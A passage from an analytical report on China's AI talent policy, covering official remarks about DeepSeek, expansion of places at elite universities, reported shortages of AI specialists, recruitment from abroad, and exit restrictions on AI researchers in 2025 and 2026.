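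News organisations gave different accounts of his reply. According to CGTN's *Chinese education minister highlights tech progress, sees opportunities for reform* (2025), a brief item posted that afternoon, he said that DeepSeek and robotics represent China's achievements in talent cultivation and technological innovation. Lu's *Ministers Promise Boost for Sci-tech Talent Cultivation & Financing* (2025), in Science and Technology Daily, gave a similar account, but said he described the worldwide attention to DeepSeek and the robots as illustrating the effect of Chinese innovation and talent cultivation.

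Xinhua, whose reporter had asked the question, left out this remark. In Xinhua's *Tech revolution led by AI brings major opportunities* (2025), Huai said that every major technological revolution places heavy demands on society, especially on education, while creating opportunities for reform. Similarly, China Daily's *Technology and skills training to the fore in industrial push* (Zhao, 2025) presented DeepSeek as an example of rapid technological change to which education must respond. A revised version published the next morning, *Developing sci-tech talent encouraged* (2025), referred to "challenges and opportunities."

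CGTN published both versions, so the split did not follow a fixed editorial line. It posted the Xinhua account as *Tech revolution led by AI brings major opportunities* (2025) nine hours after its first item. Most likely, Huai made both points and reporters chose between them. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2025), a fuller summary of his remarks, includes both.

Chinese reports help to reconstruct the order of Huai's answer. A Huanqiu feature on the Two Sessions quotes an unnamed speaker saying that DeepSeek and robots had recently attracted wide attention at home and abroad, which matches the start of Lu's account. Zhang Hai (2025), a columnist for the same site, quotes Huai as saying that DeepSeek and robots are "also" (也是) a major opportunity for education reform. The "also" suggests that he had just made another point about them, presumably the remark about talent. But Lu Yuanzhen and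 Li Xiao, who covered the corridor interviews for a Chinese newspaper, mention DeepSeek only in their own introduction to his answer.

Huai's exact wording on talent is uncertain because he spoke in Chinese and the English translations differ. CGTN's "achievements" is stronger than the "effect" in Lu's report or the "effectiveness" in China Policy's summary. In all three, his point is that DeepSeek reflects well on how China trains people. This is a mild form of the claim that Chinese universities can produce leading researchers, and it came from the minister whose department oversees those universities. Huai does not discuss where DeepSeek's staff studied in any of these accounts, or suggest that China could do without people trained abroad.

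Most of his answer was about what still had to change. He promised stronger core courses, teachers and textbooks in mathematics and computer science, more training in AI and other new fields, and more undergraduate places at leading universities. He also promised a white paper on AI education and closer ties between universities and industry, and said that over 2,000 chief engineers and 10,000 other engineers from companies were already working with universities to train students. He used DeepSeek both as a sign that the system worked and as a reason to reform it, which is consistent if the best universities are already good and the rest are not.

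### Xi on talent and self-reliance

On 6 March, the day after Huai's interview, Xi spoke about education to members of the political advisory body. The state broadcaster's report, which Beijing Institute of Technology's School of Computer Science (2025) reprinted as study material, opens with his call for education to do more to support science and the development of talent, so that capable people would emerge in large numbers and put their abilities to full use. He presented this as a requirement of China's modernisation. The opening summary names no company and does not mention people trained abroad.

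Xi's fullest statement on AI that spring came on 25 April, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top 25 or so officials. The publicity department of the same institute's party committee reprinted the official summary in a reading guide for staff and students (2025). He said that China's overall strength in AI had grown sharply in recent years but that the country still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, and he told officials to face up to the gap.

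Xi explained the self-reliance in the readout's headline as concentrating China's efforts on advanced chips and basic software, and building AI hardware and software that China could control itself. This meant independence from foreign suppliers, who could cut China off as the United States had done with its export controls on chips, but it did not rule out relying on people who had studied abroad. Xi also called for AI education at every stage of schooling and for better career support and evaluation, so that "all kinds of talent" could show their abilities. The professor who briefed the Politburo that day, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan.

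Four days later Xi visited an incubator for AI companies in Shanghai, where he told young researchers that AI was a cause for young people and urged them to tie their efforts to the country's future. The readouts of the study session and the Shanghai visit do not name DeepSeek. DeepSeek does appear in one of the guide's optional readings, an article that the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote for People's Daily a week after the February symposium. Gao attributed DeepSeek's worldwide success to its efficient algorithms and open release, and listed talent development among the areas where Chinese AI still faced major challenges.

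Xi was blunter about talent in another of the guide's required texts, a speech on science that he gave in June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released R1. He said that China's capacity for original innovation was still relatively weak and that it had too few top scientists. He wanted the country to train more of its own people and train them better, but also to adopt a "more open" talent policy and draw on expertise from around the world. He argued that a more complicated international environment was a reason for China to open up further, and that it should achieve self-reliance through cooperation. DeepSeek was already famous when Qiushi published the speech on 31 March 2025, but the text still included his remarks about the shortage of top scientists and the need for openness.

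## University places, talent shortages and limits on leaving China

In early March 2025 several of China's best universities announced that they would admit more undergraduates that year, and most of them mentioned AI. Li Jingjing, a reporter for CCTV, collected notices from six universities. Global Times' *China's top universities to expand enrollment, prioritizing strategic talent development* (2025) also covered Renmin University of China. Wuhan University gave only its total intake, but the other six announced these increases:

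| University | Extra places in 2025 | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | About 150 | A new college combining AI with other subjects |
| Peking | 150 | Information science, engineering, clinical medicine, general studies |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | 150 | AI, chips, biomedicine, health care, new energy |
| Renmin | Over 100 | AI and other fields of national need |
| China Agricultural | 500 | Food security, biomanufacturing, AI and machinery, green energy |
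| Yunnan | 300 (proposed) | Science, engineering, agriculture, medicine |

China Agricultural University added more places than Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong combined. Many of the places have little to do with AI, and some of Peking's are for medical students. *China's Top Universities Expand Enrollment to Swell Talent in AI* (Lin, 2025) leaves out the medical places, which makes Peking's plan seem more focused on technology than it is.

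Zheng Shanjie, the head of the central planning agency, said on 6 March that the Double First-Class universities, which receive extra state support to become world-class, had together added 16,000 places in 2024 and aimed to add 20,000 more in 2025. There are 147 of these universities, about 5 percent of China's universities and colleges, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Top Universities Want to Get Bigger. Literally* (2025). If the 20,000 places were split evenly, each university would gain about 136 students across all subjects.

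Most students who started in autumn 2025 will graduate in 2029. DeepSeek recruits many people as they finish a doctorate, and these students are unlikely to reach that stage before about 2033.

### Whether DeepSeek caused the expansion

Press reports mentioned the university expansion and DeepSeek together. A Reuters story carried in Miller (2025), *Top China Universities Uping AI Enrollments For Strategic AI Workforce Expansion*, reported that universities had launched courses based on DeepSeek in February, a few weeks before they announced the new places. To explain DeepSeek's success, analysts cited in the story said that China had caught up in AI because it had invested in science and engineering graduates and because the United States had restricted visas for Chinese students. Nobody in the story said that DeepSeek had led the universities to expand.

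The dates make it unlikely that DeepSeek was the main cause. The education ministry published a plan in 2023 to shift universities towards strategically important subjects, and the increase of 16,000 places came in 2024, when DeepSeek was little known outside the industry. On 19 January 2025, the day before DeepSeek released R1, the authorities published a national education plan for the years up to 2035. Reuters' *China unveils 2024-2035 plan to build 'strong education nation'* (2025) reports that the plan promised more "high-quality" undergraduate places, more graduate education and a higher proportion of doctoral students. The plan also aimed to strengthen China's technological self-sufficiency through basic research and closer ties between universities and companies, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Outline of the Plan for the Construction of China into an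 Education* (2025).

None of the notices that Li Jingjing collected mentions DeepSeek. The universities wrote about national strategic needs, new industries and their own academic strengths. Shanghai Jiao Tong and Renmin said they would "continue" to add places, and Renmin described its expansion as "closely linked" to the national education plan.

Tsinghua's reasons for admitting more undergraduates were the closest to the language that state media used about DeepSeek. The university wanted to improve its "independent training" of innovative people and support national self-reliance in science and technology, according to the Xinhua report *清华大学2025年将适度扩招本科生* ("Tsinghua to expand undergraduate admissions moderately in 2025") (Wei, 2025). But officials were using this vocabulary well before DeepSeek released R1.

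Another, simpler reason for the national increase is that more young people want to go to good universities. In 2024, 13.42 million people registered for the university entrance examination. The education scholar Xiong Bingqi expects the number of people reaching university age to peak in 2032, and says families increasingly judge the system by the chance of a place at a good university. His analysis appears in Red Star News' *"十五五"时期"双一流"高校本科扩招10万人以上* (2026) ("Double First-Class universities to add over 100,000 undergraduate places"). Chu Zhaohui, a researcher at a state education institute, told Lin that about 60 percent of young people now enter higher education, but that the best universities still have a small share of the places.

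DeepSeek may have strengthened the emphasis on AI, or helped universities argue for more places. The education minister cited it that same week as a reason for reform. DeepSeek gave officials a popular example to support a policy they had already adopted.

### Enrolment in 2026 and new AI courses

Universities slightly exceeded the 2025 target and expanded a little faster in 2026. Lin (2026), in *未来4年"双一流"高校本科扩招7.6万人以上* ("Double First-Class universities to add over 76,000 undergraduate places in the next four years"), reports education ministry figures showing that these universities added 38,000 places over 2024 and 2025, which means 22,000 in 2025 alone, and another 24,000 in 2026. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 requires at least 100,000 new places. Universities can meet that target by adding about 19,000 a year from 2027, fewer than they added in 2026.

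The 2026 places leaned towards engineering. The University of Science and Technology Beijing put all 90 of its extra places into new materials, chips, computing, AI and related fields. Xi'an Jiaotong University added 360, mainly in manufacturing, energy and "embodied intelligence" (AI that controls robots and other machines). But the Central University of Finance and Economics also added 100. In November the planning agency again cited the growing university-age population and said it would link central funding to the expansion of places, according to Zhu (2026) in *今年"双一流"高校扩大本科招生2.4万人* ("Double First-Class universities expand undergraduate admissions by 24,000 this year").

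Universities can change courses faster than admissions. By March 2025, Tsinghua had tried out AI tools in 117 courses and was preparing 38 general courses about AI, Wei reports. Fudan University offered more than 110 AI courses, according to Huanqiu. In December 2024, also before R1's release, the education ministry issued instructions on AI teaching in schools. Under these, younger primary pupils try the technology out, older primary and junior secondary pupils learn to understand and use it, and senior secondary students work on projects.

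### Reports of a shortage

State media reported a severe shortage of AI specialists in the same weeks that they praised DeepSeek. In *Concerted efforts necessary to bridge AI talent gap*, a China Daily column of 11 March, Fang (2025) cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that China could be short of up to 4 million AI professionals by 2030. Fang blamed courses that lag behind the industry and rigid boundaries between university departments.

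Global Times published a similar warning one month after its columnist wrote that innovation no longer relied on foreign-educated people. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the paper that China had the world's largest higher education system, but its top innovators still fell short of advanced international standards in number and quality.

DeepSeek's success increased the demand for staff. Xinhua Viewpoint (2025), a feature series, quoted an executive of the recruitment site Zhaopin as saying that DeepSeek had sped up the use of AI across industries and that companies had raised pay to compete. In February, advertisements for algorithm engineers on Zhaopin were up 46.8 percent on a year earlier. The number of people looking for AI jobs had risen by more than 200 percent, which suggests that the shortage was more of qualified candidates than of applicants.

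McKinsey's estimate is compatible with the claim that Chinese universities can produce leading researchers, because a country can be short of millions of AI workers and still train a few hundred who are among the best in the world. McKinsey put demand at 6 million people and supply at about 2 million, which is some ten thousand times the number of people credited on DeepSeek's V3 report. Most of the missing workers would apply AI in ordinary companies.

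The extra university places will not close a gap of that size either. If the universities keep each year's increase, they will have admitted about 116,000 additional students between 2024 and 2026. Even if all of them studied AI, they would fill about 3 percent of the gap by 2030.

Wang Liang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, described a shortage that matters more for talent self-sufficiency. He told Xinhua Viewpoint that China most urgently needed basic researchers and people who know both AI and the industry that uses it. China needed the basic researchers, he said, because its algorithms lacked originality and it made too few of its own advanced chips. The Global Times columnist believed China could now supply these kinds of people by itself. Neither Wang Liang nor Wang Peng gave numbers, but if they were right, China had not yet trained enough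 of these people at home by the spring of 2025, though it might in time.

### Recruiting from abroad

Chinese employers and officials continued to look abroad for staff. Xinhua Viewpoint's report on the shortage includes a robotics specialist from the Technical University of Munich who had come back from Germany for a job fair because she thought she could develop faster in China. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers were returning by June 2026. A caption to that article presents DeepSeek's rise as proof that elite Chinese researchers can succeed without working for American companies. This makes DeepSeek an argument for coming home, which suggests that China still needs people who left. The share of DeepSeek authors with US ties was larger in 2026 than in 2025.

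China also introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreigners who work in science and technology. Applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer, which makes it easier to come and look for work. The visa covers far more than AI, and returnees who are still Chinese citizens do not need it.

The government would have little reason to make such efforts if it thought foreign training had lost its value, so it has not adopted the columnist's view as policy. Recruiting abroad does not prove that Chinese laboratories would fail without returnees and foreigners, because countries with plenty of good researchers, such as the United States, do it too.

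### Permission to travel

In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the hedge fund High-Flyer was holding their passports. High-Flyer could have done this without an order from officials, so the report alone does not establish a government policy.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that senior AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. On 28 September it reported that officials had begun telling founders of well-known start-ups and heads of strategically important companies about wider travel limits. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips, according to an account of the report by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. The authorities planned to add more people over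 time.

The reported system is selective. According to the Taiwanese site Newtalk, Bloomberg said that it was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list. In Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控* (2026) ("China tightens exit controls on AI talent"), an executive at a Chinese AI chip company said that staff with access to secrets had faced restrictions for years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. The executive said that their own family could still travel and their children could apply to study abroad.

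Limits on leaving China seem to be increasingly common in private technology companies. University researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies already faced such limits, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화* ("China tightens control of key AI and chip talent"; Jeong, 2026). Almost everything known about the recent extension comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

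The published law is narrower than the practice Bloomberg describes. In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued new exit and entry rules that took effect on 15 September. Article 4, in the text published by Xinhua, allows the commerce ministry and other authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years, but sets no time limit for this one. The authorities must normally explain a ban in writing and tell the person how to challenge it, but Article 6 lets them withhold this notice where it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

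These rules do not require AI researchers to ask permission before travelling, and do not mention their families. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) write in *841 号令深度解读* ("Order 841 explained in depth") that the order creates no new general requirement for approval to leave. Bloomberg reported the restrictions on Alibaba and DeepSeek staff months before the order took effect, so the order cannot be the origin of those restrictions. It does give officials another way to stop someone who ignores them.

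It is unclear how broadly officials will apply Article 4. Its wording requires both a breach and a possible danger to national security. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade controls, reads it more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific rule. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the government can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders will learn what the rules mean only from actual cases.

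### Why the state wants them to stay

Most of the evidence suggests that the authorities fear losing technology to the United States. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were meant to prevent this, and that concern had grown after the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. In March 2026 news organisations reported that China had barred the head of Manus from leaving, and in April the planning agency blocked the deal. Article 4 also covers technology crossing the border and does not mention a shortage of staff.

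The travel limits are weak evidence that China lacks domestically trained talent, because a government with plenty of researchers can still fear leaks. An engineer who knows how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor, and the damage would be the same even if ten equally good engineers stayed behind.

The limits on leaving China may reflect a belief that the best people are hard to replace, as well as a wish to protect secrets. Bloomberg wrote that China treats leading AI engineers as strategic assets, and the people it described as affected are founders, executives and top specialists, not ordinary programmers. These people usually also know the most secrets, so their seniority fits either motive. Extending the limits to families fits both motives too, since a researcher whose children are in China is more likely to return from a conference. The authorities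 probably want to keep both the knowledge and the people, and they have published nothing that separates the two motives.

The limits on leaving China could also worsen the talent shortage. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave, before they become important enough for officials to restrict them. Chinese researchers already working abroad face a similar choice, because those who take a senior job at home may now lose the freedom to leave again.
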